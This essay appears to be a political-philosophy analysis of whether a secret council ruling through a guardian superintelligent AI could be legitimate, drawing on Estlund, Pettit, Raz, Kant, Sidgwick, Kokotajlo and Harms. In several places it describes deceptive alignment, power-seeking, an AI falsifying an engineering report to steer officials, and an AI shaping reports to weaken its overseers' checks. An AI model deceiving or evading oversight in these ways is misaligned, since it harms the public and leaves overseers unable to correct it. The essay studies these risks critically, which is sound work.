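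The first kind of evidence might not distinguish a well-behaved AI from a patient deceiver. Rost cites work by Hubinger and colleagues on "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves as its makers want during evaluation and pursues other goals once in use. He also cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for an AI tend to involve gaining and keeping power. Acton's warning about power could therefore apply even to a machine that felt no ambition or greed.

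### Objections to a faultless ruler

Even if the guardian AI met all three requirements and everybody knew it, the political philosopher David Estlund would still deny that it had a right to rule. Rost reports that Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a neighbour who understands tax law can tell a man how to fill in his return, but her knowledge does not give her the right to spend his refund.

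Estlund also requires anyone who claims authority over others to have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He leaves the boundaries of "qualified" partly open, but he means to exclude crazy or vicious views, not every mistaken one. A devout farmer might accept that the AI predicts epidemics perfectly and still deny that a machine can know what a human life is for. If her view qualifies, the AI's wisdom cannot justify its rule over her, even if that wisdom is real. A defender of the AI could say that anyone who rejects a proven moral authority is unreasonable and does not qualify. The argument then depends on who decides which views qualify, and under the reference council the stewards would decide.

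Bentham's Bulldog is unmoved by these worries. He says that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that nobody wants people who know nothing about cancer to help choose which treatments to develop. But in both cases people delegate authority and can take it back. His argument from scale is better. Most future beings may be digital minds, he argues, and if an AI is more likely than people to respect their interests, its rule might benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say. Someone could accept all of Estlund's reasoning and still decide that an illegitimate ruler was worth accepting for those benefits. But that is true only if the AI's moral judgement is sound, and nobody has a way to confirm that.

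Philip Pettit, a theorist of republican freedom, objects to having any master, even a kind one. On his definition, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces the interference to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that people would live under it as pets live with a kind owner.

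Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator. An AI that consulted people and carried out their wishes would be an improvement, but Pettit's kind of freedom also requires that citizens be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, and in the end to overthrow it. They could not overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow thinks freedom could be preserved if the AI's designers made it incapable of ever wanting to harm people, but he doubts that anyone could do this. He adds that an AI with permanently fixed motives might hold on to a mistaken idea of people's interests.

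Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument ought to hope that God does not exist, because even a perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anybody's life and nobody could overthrow him. Luck also quotes Pettit's suggestion that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain a state free of domination. Some republicans will accept the conclusion about God. For everyone else the objection is a real difficulty, but it helps only a ruler whose goodness is beyond question. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose idea of God Luck uses, derives God's goodness from his perfect knowledge and freedom. No engineer has a comparable proof about a machine, and the reference council would put seven fallible people in charge of one.

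The political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality. On Rost's account, this means institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. A guardian AI could give everyone's interests equal weight when it decided to close a border, but a seasonal worker stranded on the wrong side would know only that she had lost her wages. She may not be able to tell from a central bank's interest rates whether it treats her as an equal either, but she can see that she has one vote, like everyone else, for the parliament that can change the bank's mandate. A secret council would give her no comparable evidence of her equality.

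### Raz's reply and the problem of the record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers defenders of guardian AI more help than anyone else discussed here. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A sailor who wants to keep off the rocks can use a tide table without understanding the astronomy behind it, and she can tell that it works because her boat stays afloat. Similarly, people who want to avoid an epidemic might have good reason to follow an AI whose reasoning they could never reconstruct. This also answers part of Estlund's complaint, because the AI's authority comes from the service it provides, not merely from its superior knowledge.

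The sailor can check the table against the sea, though. According to Rost, Raz confined his account to cases where people can judge the authority's performance for themselves, and a guardian AI would make that difficult. It would change the conditions for comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

Even an honest record could be weak evidence that the guardian works. Suppose that the AI closes borders during twenty outbreaks and no pandemic follows. If each outbreak had a one in twenty chance of becoming a pandemic without the closures, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them would have. A perfect record would then be less than three times as likely under a perfect guardian as under a useless one.

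Better measures might help, but Rost sees a regress. People need good measures to evaluate the AI, and the AI may be the only one able to judge whether those measures capture what people care about. He may be too pessimistic about simple outcomes, since anyone can count the dead after an epidemic. His worry applies better when the AI claims to have improved something like justice or humanity's long-term prospects.

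Secrecy creates a further problem for Raz's account, which is about directives that people follow, because a hidden AI would give the public no directives. The seasonal worker would experience the border closure as an order from her own government, or perhaps as a cancelled ferry. Only the stewards could follow the AI's directives and examine its record, so Raz's account could at best justify the AI's authority over the stewards.

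### Rost's test for an AI in government

Rost proposes six conditions for any AI that takes a role in government. People must be able to accept its authority as legitimate. Somebody must be able to demand explanations from it and penalise it (accountability). Human institutions must be able to correct it or shut it down (corrigibility). The people it governs must have effective ways to contest what it does (non-domination). It should decide only what lower levels of government cannot handle (subsidiarity), and the rest of the system must be able to survive its failure (resilience). Rost says a proposal that fails any one of these conditions is inadequate.

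Rost tests each condition on a real case before applying it to a superintelligence. For legitimacy, he uses COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it but required warnings about its limits. Rost reads the ruling as letting the program inform a sentence but not determine it. The program's workings were hidden because its developer claimed them as a trade secret, not because they were too hard to understand. For corrigibility, he uses Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC. Cincinnatus dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, although the law allowed him six months. Rost attributes the success of such arrangements partly to social pressure and to the consequences a dictator would have faced for staying on.

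The superintelligence he then considers is much more constrained than the reference council's guardian AI. Its constitutional mandate is limited to a specified field, and other levels of government keep all their remaining powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must reauthorise it periodically. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. It still fails four of the six conditions, and he considers these failures structural, meaning that they would persist however it was built.

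| Condition | Existing institution | Rost's finding for a superintelligence | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS | Citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot follow | Structural; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations or be sure of penalising it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | Nobody has shown how to make it accept correction | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
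| Non-domination | European Commission | Its power over people comes from the gap in ability | Structural; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Its success creates pressure to widen its mandate | Structural; better design might solve it |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design might solve it |

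Under subsidiarity, Rost describes several ways the mandate could grow. Legislatures might give the AI new fields because it had done well in the old ones. The AI might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards because it had succeeded. Since policy problems overlap, it could also usually find a reason to move into the next field. In the reference council, four stewards could extend the mandate in an afternoon without any of these developments.

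His most original claim is that the checks on a superintelligence could all fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governors and politicians can still replace them. One weak check does not weaken the others, because legislators have their own economists who can tell whether inflation is on target. But understanding a superintelligence's reasons, evaluating its performance and contesting its decisions would all require an overseer who can form an independent view of what it is doing. An overseer who lost that ability would lose all three checks.

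Suppose that each of three checks misses a serious abuse one time in five. All three will miss the same abuse 0.8 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but 20 per cent of the time if they always fail together. A stewardship council that kept minutes, audited the AI and voted on its orders would in effect have only one check if every steward relied on the AI to explain the minutes, the audit and the orders.

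Rost's paper is a conceptual argument by a single author, with no experiments or data, and he discloses that he runs an organisation that studies this kind of problem. Its central result is partly a matter of definition. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for ordinary checks to work, so ordinary checks fail under a radical gap by definition. The paper leaves open the factual question of whether a particular AI would be that far ahead in a particular field.

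He anticipates the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail conditions drawn from democratic theory. He replies that the conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them to fail everything. His reply shows that the test distinguishes central banks from COMPAS, but not that any superintelligence could pass it. He also admits that existing institutions do not meet all six conditions perfectly, which makes his rule about failing any one of them look too strict. He considers only a single AI, though he allows that several systems checking one another might do better. These criticisms do not undermine his point about shared dependence, which is the part of the paper a designer could use.

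### Whether democracy would justify the AI's rule

None of this proves that a public vote would solve the problem. Steingrüber and Baum examine the case for letting everyone affected by an AI decide its values, and they find it unfinished. They think the most promising argument concerns coercion. An AI that refuses to let its users do something need not issue any commands, because it can simply prevent them, and the people who chose its values are then the ones coercing the users. To show that democracy is the remedy, its supporters would have to prove four things:

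- that people can really be coerced through an AI's values;
- that such coercion would be unjustified;
- that a democratic procedure could justify it;
- that experts could not prevent or justify it without such a procedure.

They doubt the first claim for ordinary products. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its owner can use a different assistant or walk to the shop. They also think experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that several AIs with different values were always available. The reference council has only one guardian AI, and nobody can opt out of its decisions, so the democratic case is stronger there than for consumer products.

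The third claim is the weak one. Any voting procedure rests on moral assumptions, such as that every vote should count equally, and a vote cannot justify its own assumptions. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI. These difficulties count against democracy as a complete justification, but they don't support a council that skips voting altogether.

Another argument for democracy is that large groups make better decisions. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a group of seven reaches the right decision by majority 71 per cent of the time, and a group of 101 about 98 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum warn that voters rarely meet these assumptions, that the theorem could also be applied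 to a group of experts, and that it assumes there is a right answer. Seven stewards who had all read the same briefing from the same AI would be far from independent, and in the worst case would be no more reliable than one. Steingrüber and Baum favour mixing expert judgement with public participation, with safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable.

### What the stewards would add

If the guardian AI is fit to rule, the stewards contribute nothing when they agree with it and probably make things worse when they disagree. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a superior AI to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If the AI is unfit to rule, the stewards must notice its mistakes, know what to do instead and resist using the AI for their own ends. They would then need the competence and virtue that Dahl doubted any small group had.

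A proposer might answer that the AI could be fit to find the means but unfit to choose the ends, so the stewards would choose them. Sparrow considers a similar arrangement, in which an AI serves as executive rather than legislature. This is a sensible way to use the AI, but it leaves the stewards with the moral questions, where a small group's claim to special competence is weakest. It also lets them impose their answers far more effectively than earlier guardians could. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that enforcement by AI may give unprecedented legal power to the humans who control it.

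A more modest answer is that the stewards would be a veto council that intervened only if the AI went badly wrong. The comparison with Carlsen is less damaging here, because a beginner who cannot improve Carlsen's moves can still recognize obvious misbehavior. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to make decisions in consultation with AI until it has clearly surpassed them, and he wants a legal process for taking power back if the handover comes early. He objects to vetoes over an AI that has already proved itself, but this council would guard against one that may not have.

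The catch helps only if the stewards are good enough at recognising disasters. Suppose that one order in a hundred would be disastrous, and that letting it through does 20 units of harm, while blocking a good order does one. Stewards who catch half the disasters and wrongly block 5 per cent of the good orders prevent 10 units of harm per hundred orders and cause about 5, so the catch is worth having. If they catch only a tenth of the disasters, they prevent 2 units and still cause about 5, and people would be safer without them. An AI that had turned against its makers would have a strong reason to write reports that lowered the stewards' success rate, so figures from calm times could be misleading.

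The stewards would also be worst at recognising moral mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people's uncorrected moral errors tend to be the ones they least want to correct, so an AI's most radical advice would go most strongly against their wishes. If the AI proposed spending a fortune to reduce wild animal suffering, a steward could not easily tell whether it had malfunctioned or had noticed something important that humans preferred to ignore. The stewards' oversight would work better against obvious catastrophes, such as an order that would kill millions, than against strange proposals that might be right.

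Holding the catch requires virtue as well as competence, since stewards could sell their vetoes. The catch also does not end domination. In Pettit's account, citizens are free because they can check their rulers themselves, so a check held by seven strangers leaves them dependent on the strangers' goodwill. A proposer who relied on this reply would have to remove the reference council's power to give orders, and would still need a separate argument for keeping the catch's holders secret and letting them choose their own successors.

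## Checking whether a secret council can be authorised

Plato's citizens knew who ruled them, but a secret council hides from the people it protects. Even a veto council that guarded only against a faulty AI would have to justify that secrecy, and the reference council has more to justify because it gives orders.

Authorising a body gives it a right to decide, so that people have a reason to accept its decisions because of who made them. Political philosophers call this kind of authority content-independent. A driver may think a speed limit foolish and still accept that she owes the fine for breaking it, because the legislature had the right to set the limit. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches secret government through this feature of authority. The feature is awkward for a hidden council, because a decision cannot gain standing from its maker if nobody knows who the maker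 is.

### What the public loses

People cannot consent to a government they don't know they have. Some philosophers have argued that people silently consent to a state by continuing to live in it, but even silent consent requires knowing what one is accepting. Defenders of a secret council might argue instead that people would consent if they knew the facts. Surgeons reason this way when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they cannot ask the patient, whereas the council's members could ask the public and have chosen not to. The members would also be guessing the public's answer when their own power depends on it.

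People cannot contest the council's decisions. Suppose the guardian AI sets out to close a port by altering an engineering report so that the harbour wall looks unsafe. The transport minister, who has never heard of the council, closes the port. A shipping company sues, and the court examines the wall. If the company wins, it has disproved only the false reason for the closure, and the AI can close the port some other way. Voters can dismiss the minister, but the council stays in power. Any ruler whom nobody can check dominates people in Pettit's sense, but people who know about the ruler can at least complain and organise.

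Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the claim that secrecy is necessary. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses the Polish leaders who helped the United States with its secret programme of extraordinary rendition, which moved terrorism suspects between countries without legal process. The leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and considered their help a necessary security measure. Intelligence cooperation between the two countries fell under a NATO classification called Cosmic Top Secret. The post accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary but questions whether necessity is enough to make it legitimate, since people cannot hold officials to account for things they know nothing about. The Polish leaders may have been right about Russia, but only the people who used necessity to justify the programme could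 judge whether it was necessary.

### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political principles, which he called maxims. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. Roughly, if a ruler has to hide his principle because announcing it would make everyone resist, the principle is unjust. One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one between its provinces. If it announced that it absorbs any state that gets in its way, small states would unite or rival powers would step in, and the plan would fail.

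The reference council fails Kant's test because it would not survive announcing its maxim. That maxim would be something like this: seven people who choose their own successors will use a superintelligent AI to govern everyone, without telling them, because the seven judge this to be best. If the council announced it, journalists would hunt for the stewards, governments would try to seize the AI or switch it off, and many people would refuse to be governed this way.

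A proposer has some good replies, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan to raid the local mafia. If they announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. Kant's defenders can answer that the police should test a more general maxim, such as "we raid criminals without warning", which they could announce safely. But the proposer can generalise too, with a maxim such as "officials may conceal a protective measure if revealing it would defeat it". Anyone could announce that maxim, and it covers both the raid and the council. Kant did not say how general a maxim should be, and innocent secrets fail the test if it is very specific, while almost everything passes if it is very general.

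The legal philosopher David Luban suggested a way to repair the test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses it. If a plan would fail once made public, that is a sign of injustice only when whatever would defeat it rests at least partly on good moral grounds. Hiding the AI's location from a thief is no sign of injustice, because he has no such grounds for stealing it. But if the council had to be hidden from a woman who would oppose it because she had no say in it, that would be a sign of injustice, since her objection is a good moral one. Panic based on a misunderstanding of what the AI does would count for little, though stewards would be tempted to dismiss every objection as that kind of panic.

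Passing Kant's test would not authorise a council either. Kant intended the test only to detect injustice and did not claim that every maxim that passes is just. He noted that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any rebellion, because the announcement does not weaken him. So the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass. A guardian AI that nobody could resist might publish all its plans without risk, and anyone whose proposal assumes such an AI has to explain why it should operate in secret.

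### A morality for the few

The classic defence of secrecy comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that breaking a useful moral rule can do more good than harm as long as few people copy the rule-breaker. If the rule-breaker defended the act openly, others would copy it, so an act that is right when done secretly can be wrong when done openly. Sidgwick added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret. He admitted that these conclusions were paradoxical.

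A proposer could argue that a stewardship council should rule in secret to preserve people's belief that they govern themselves. People benefit from this belief, the argument goes, because they take part in politics and obey laws they regard as their own. The belief would collapse if the stewards ruled openly, but secret rule would let people keep it and have the AI's protection too. Kant's test may not rule out this argument, because the maxim "use whatever means best serve the general happiness" is so general that a rational public might not reject it.

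Sen and Williams made the best-known attack on this outlook in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). They used the term "Government House utilitarianism" for arrangements in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share the elite's beliefs. (Government House was the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence.) They wrote that few utilitarians would welcome such arrangements and that nobody else has good reason to. Luban called Sidgwick's version, which conceals even the existence of a secret, "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

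The remark about who would welcome these arrangements offers little argument and is too strong. A father whose child survives an epidemic because of the guardian AI has reason to welcome it. Sen and Williams make a better argument. A government that tries to satisfy people's preferences has to find out what they are, which takes research and institutions, and those institutions change the preferences. A guardian AI could do the research easily, but it would also affect what people want through the news, jobs and dangers it allowed to reach them. If the stewards then found that the public was content, they could not tell whether they had satisfied people's wishes or produced them. Open governments also shape preferences, but their critics can point this out.

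In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams. They argue that anyone who judges acts by their consequences seems bound to accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. But according to Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality*, they also accept that the consequences usually give strong reasons for openness. So even on their view, the council's proposer would have to show that it was an exception. This is harder to show for an institution than for a single act. A doctor who lies once to a dying patient knows roughly what the lie will do, whereas the founders of a council would be approving whatever secret orders their successors might give.

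Sidgwick was cautious about his own doctrine. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a useful rule would do no harm on the whole. Disapproval can restrain bad conduct only if people hear about it, and concealment usually damages the concealer's own habits of honesty. He also concluded that when professions let their members relax an ordinary moral rule, the exemption mostly serves the members' convenience rather than the community. These points all apply to a secret council of seven people who would have to lie to everyone they knew for the rest of their careers.

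A proposal based on Sidgwick's argument is also hard to judge, because a proposer who believes that some truths are only for the few may give whatever reasons are useful for the people judging it to believe, whether or not those reasons are true.

### Secrets that the public approves in advance

Democracies have secret services and sealed court files, so secrecy alone cannot disqualify the council. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson on a conflict that "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". Voters need information to hold a government to account, but they may also want it to pursue policies that would fail if they were public.

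A public can deal with this conflict by openly debating the rules for keeping secrets, even though it cannot debate the secrets. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson allow secret government operations if the use of such methods is "justified at some point in a deliberative process". This is the best reply a defender of a secret council can give, because it accepts that rulers need the public's approval and claims that they can have it.

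The reply works well for some ordinary secrets. When a citizen requests a document, an agency may decline to say whether it exists, because even refusing to release it would reveal too much. American lawyers call this a Glomar response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule permitting such responses is acceptable if people have publicly discussed the grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. Everyone then knows that the agency may be hiding something and why the law allows it. Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, also wants someone independent of the officials who concealed the information to review their decision.

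People can meaningfully approve a council in this way only if they know that it exists, what it is for, what it may not do and who can end it. The table compares the reference council with an intelligence agency that a legislature set up by an open law.

| What must be public | Why it matters | Intelligence agency under an open law | Reference council |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the body exists | Nobody can approve or oppose an unknown body | The law names it | Fails: only the stewards know |
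| Its remit | People can weigh its purpose against its powers | The law lists its tasks | Fails: the stewards can order anything |
| Its limits | Outsiders can recognise an abuse if they discover one | The law forbids some methods, and courts or committees can enforce it | Fails: the only limit is the need for four votes |
| Who can end it | Approval that nobody can withdraw is alienated authority | The legislature can repeal the law | Fails: nobody outside has the power |

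Real agencies sometimes break these rules, and legislators sometimes find out late, but when they do, they have a rule to enforce.

A proposer might try to fill the gaps with a very general law that lets the state set up any secret body it needs to prevent a global catastrophe. Such a law has the same weakness as a very general maxim. Citizens who voted for it might have been thinking of a team of codebreakers or a hidden stockpile of vaccine, and their approval would not extend to a machine that governs them.

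A more specific law would do better. It could set out a stewardship council's powers and limits while letting the government refuse to say whether such a council had started work. Citizens could then debate the idea and repeal the law if they changed their minds. Someone outside the council would still have to know enough to confirm that the stewards had obeyed the repeal. Because the law would reveal the possibility of hidden rule, it would not work for a council whose purpose depends on nobody suspecting anything, but it might suit one that only needed to hide its members' names and the AI's location.

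The stewards could also promise to explain everything afterwards, which Gutmann and Thompson's phrase "at some point" seems to allow, but they can postpone the explanation for ever if they choose the date.

### Building the AI in secret

If the public was never to know about the guardian AI, its developers would have to build it in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that nobody should do this. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

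He guessed that AI companies were announcing new capabilities three to nine months after developing them. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. During that time they would use the system to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

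Many of the decisions he lists are moral ones, such as whether the AI should lie for the greater good, which side it should take in a conflict between the government and the company, and whether the people in charge should retrain it until it stops reaching conclusions that embarrass them. Dahl saw no reason to trust specialists more than anyone else on such questions.

Kokotajlo worries most about faults that lead an AI to prevent its makers from noticing and correcting them, because a single one could be catastrophic. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for such faults. If each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one notices it is about 7 per cent with seven stewards, 26 per cent with 30 reviewers and 95 per cent with 300. Real reviewers are not independent, so the gain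 would be smaller, and a well-hidden fault might escape all of them. But outsiders are less likely than insiders to share the project's blind spots.

Even if the AI worked as its makers intended, the same few people would have unprecedented power, and they could order the AI to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo doubts that bringing in the President would help much. A President who shared the secret would tend to see a whistleblower as a traitor and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak it.

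Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought that openness would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AI aggressively to seize power, so the best protection was for good people to win first. He now believes that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would find out about a secret project even if the American public did not. His example is the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also decided that he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, since even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

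The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept out the wrong people, but it is only one case, and the project's rival was a powerful state with spies. Secrecy may work better against a terrorist group or a small company. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner under openness, and he doesn't want to publish everything. Under his proposals, companies would keep a model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run it, away from terrorists. They would publish what their best systems can do and why they think those systems are safe, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and let employees criticise the safety case in public. The danger of misuse is therefore a good reason to hide the weights, but not the AI's existence.

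One reader commented on the essay that publicity would leave the real power with the people who choose the AI's goals, because no existing method lets humanity as a whole choose them. Kokotajlo says that under his proposals the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from many more people. His measures would do more to expose errors than to give anyone authority. People would need that information before they could authorise a guardian AI, but they would also have to be asked for their authorisation.

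### Known models with restricted uses

In 2026, companies are limiting who can use the full abilities of their strongest models, which can look like the beginning of rule by a trusted few. Suppose a company announces a model with dangerous hacking skills and lets only a small group of approved testers use them in full. The argument for this restriction is that it prevents misuse, since a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

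This is not a secret council, because the public knows that the model exists, what the company is withholding and why. Outsiders can also examine the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models, some before release. If it reported that this model sometimes launched attacks nobody had asked for, a legislator could propose a law in response. The model also doesn't govern anyone, and people who dislike the company's terms can use something else.

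However, the public has not approved the arrangement in Gutmann and Thompson's sense, because the company alone decided what to withhold and whom to trust with it. A company that kept its strongest model unannounced and used it to steer events would come much closer to the reference council. Kokotajlo estimated in 2025 that new capabilities already go unannounced for several months.

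## Choosing the stewards

Even if a law openly permitted a stewardship council, someone would still have to choose its members. Dahl's doubts are mostly about the people who would rule, so a proposer who cannot explain how to find suitable stewards has not answered him, however careful the rest of the design is.

### Harms's five people

Max Harms's five stewards come from a plan he published in 2024 for building a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction. The AI's only aim is to help the people in charge of it, whom he calls the principal, find and fix its flaws, and it has no moral aims of its own. If the principal ordered a biological weapon, Harms writes, the AI should check repeatedly that they understood the consequences, and then build it.

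The plan's moral safety therefore depends almost entirely on the principal. Harms envisions a group of about five people whom various governments have chosen for being wise, benevolent and stable. The AI would follow the group's consensus rather than any one member's wishes, and existing institutions such as courts would handle disputes within the group. He thinks the board of a non-profit with a good record would be a worse but still plausible principal. He does not propose secrecy. If the group were secret, courts could hardly settle its disputes, because they would not know it existed. He writes that developers should abandon the plan if nobody could stay good while holding ultimate power.

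One reader replied that choosing the stewards might be a dealbreaker. The reader did not trust governments to find five wise and benevolent people, and was not sure who to name either. An AI good enough at philosophy to help the five stay wise might have changed the reader's mind, as might a way to tell real benevolence from the kind people display while they have little power.

Harms answered that he did not trust governments to agree on this either. But he believed that suitable small groups exist, and that he would have a good chance of assembling one given a year, plenty of money, access to people and no pressure. The reader asked how he would do it. Testing people for wisdom raises many of the same problems as testing an AI, because nobody has a good definition of wisdom, candidates can game the test, and people may behave differently once they have the job.

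Harms said there was no trick to choosing stewards. He would ask people he already trusted how they would run the search, and look for names that came up independently. He would spend days with people with a reputation for trustworthiness and try to understand how they had earned it. He would favour older people who had come through intense pressure without changing deeply, who changed their minds when they heard good arguments, and who had little to gain. He would also want a varied group, since agreement among very different people is less likely to be groupthink.

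He admitted that he could not do this reliably if people were trying to manipulate, deceive or pressure him. That is a large exception, because people have more reason to lie for control of a superintelligence than for almost anything else. Harms would prefer to halt research on more capable AI until humanity is better organised, but he offers his plan to those who will build it anyway.

### Who would do the choosing

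Governments can investigate a candidate's finances, friends and past, and stewards from rival countries would watch one another. But a government with one seat to fill on a body that controls a superintelligence will probably choose someone loyal. If every government can veto every candidate, the stewards chosen will be people who offend nobody. If five governments each find one candidate in five acceptable, for unrelated reasons, about one candidate in 3,000 will suit them all, and that person may have done so by never taking a firm position on anything. Vetting would also make a secret council harder to keep secret, because each government's leader, intelligence chief and vetting staff would have to know about it.

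The AI's developer might choose the stewards because it was the first to have a system that needed oversight. Its staff know the system and probably know which outsiders understand its dangers, but they are also likely to pick people who think as they do. A steward appointed by the company would find it hard to conclude that the company had built the AI wrongly.

Co-optation suits a secret council best. The stewards know what the work involves, they can watch a candidate for years without telling him why, and nobody outside needs to know about the vacancy. On the reference council, though, four stewards can decide every appointment, so a faction that wins four seats can keep them.

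A proposer who wanted some public involvement could disguise the steward's office as a public one. Voters would elect, for instance, the chair of an international health commission, and the winner would also become a steward. She would have faced opponents and reporters, and voters could remove her at the next election. But they would be judging her on vaccines and hospital budgets, and their votes could not authorise powers they didn't know about. Anyone who did know about them would have a strong reason to run or to fund another candidate, and the stewards could use the guardian AI to influence the result.

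Choosing stewards by lot, or sortition, gives no advantage to people who want the job. It might also select someone who has worked a season abroad and knows how a closed border affects people like her. But citizen panels chosen by lot work in public, and a secret draw has problems that they avoid. Nobody outside can check that it was fair, and the rulers in Plato's *Republic* rigged theirs. Some of the people drawn will refuse. If half do, filling seven seats means telling about fourteen strangers the secret, and the seven who refuse will have no duty to the council. Some of those who accept may be unable to follow the AI's briefings.

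The guardian AI could probably judge character better than any committee. It could read everything a candidate had written in forty years and compare it with what the candidate had done. If the AI is trustworthy, its choices might be the best available. If it isn't, it will choose stewards who won't notice its faults, and they will fail at the task they are needed for.

All these methods can fail without attracting notice. For each one, the table lists a sign of failure and the people who might see it if the council were secret.

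| Who chooses | What would suggest a bad choice | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Stewards vote in national blocs or report to their capitals | Other stewards; rival intelligence services |
| The developer | Stewards never decide against the developer's interests | The developer's own staff |
| Existing stewards | New members resemble the old ones and dissent dies out | The stewards |
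| Voters, for a disguised office | Candidates spend far more than the visible job is worth | Journalists, who would not know the reason |
| A lot | The same kinds of people keep winning the draw | Whoever runs the draw |
| The guardian AI | Stewards approve orders that contain planted errors | Someone who can plant errors without the AI's knowledge |

Whether the developer, the existing stewards or a lottery chooses the stewards, the people best placed to notice a bad choice are those who made the selection. A suspicious mix of members may also be too weak a sign to prove that anyone cheated, since a fair draw from equal numbers of men and women would give one sex at least six of the seven seats one time in eight.

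### Recognising wisdom

Choosing wise stewards requires someone who can recognise wisdom. If only a wise person can do that, somebody must already have recognised the wisdom of the person choosing, and so on without end. Harms's search begins with people he trusts, so it can be no better than his judgement of them. Independent recommendations help, but less than they seem to, because people who have read the same books and attended the same conferences will tend to admire the same person. Five of them might name her without having discussed it.

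One could stop the regress by arguing that recognising an ability is easier than having it. A patient who could never perform an operation can find out how many of a surgeon's patients recovered, and a poor chess player can look up the ratings of good ones. This argument is good where results are visible and people agree on what counts as success. Past results would help people find stewards who could judge an epidemic forecast, but would not help much in finding stewards who could weigh the lives saved against the livelihoods lost, because people have no agreed way to check the answer, as Steingrüber and Baum observed about moral experts.

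Elections face the same regress, since voters need some wisdom to pick a wise candidate, but voters can correct a bad choice by dismissing the winner. Dahl's delegated authority therefore requires less foresight from the people who grant it. The public could not dismiss the reference council's stewards, so its founders would have to choose well the first time or rely on the stewards to remove one another.

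### Who wants the job

Socrates says in the *Republic* that a city is best governed when its rulers are the people least eager to rule. Psychologists have studied whether callous people are more common among leaders than among everyone else.

In *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 professionals whom their companies had selected for management training. Psychopathy, as they measured it, includes callousness, manipulation and impulsive behaviour. About 4 per cent of the group scored above the usual cut-off, a higher rate than in the general community. More important for choosing stewards, the companies rated people with more psychopathic traits higher for charisma and presentation but lower for responsibility and performance, and an interview panel would see their charisma before it saw their work.

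Four per cent of 203 is only about eight people, however, and the companies had not picked the group at random. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay and colleagues, 2019) used far more data, combining 92 independent samples. It found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but tended to be slightly less effective as leaders. Among women, the tendencies had almost no connection with becoming a leader.

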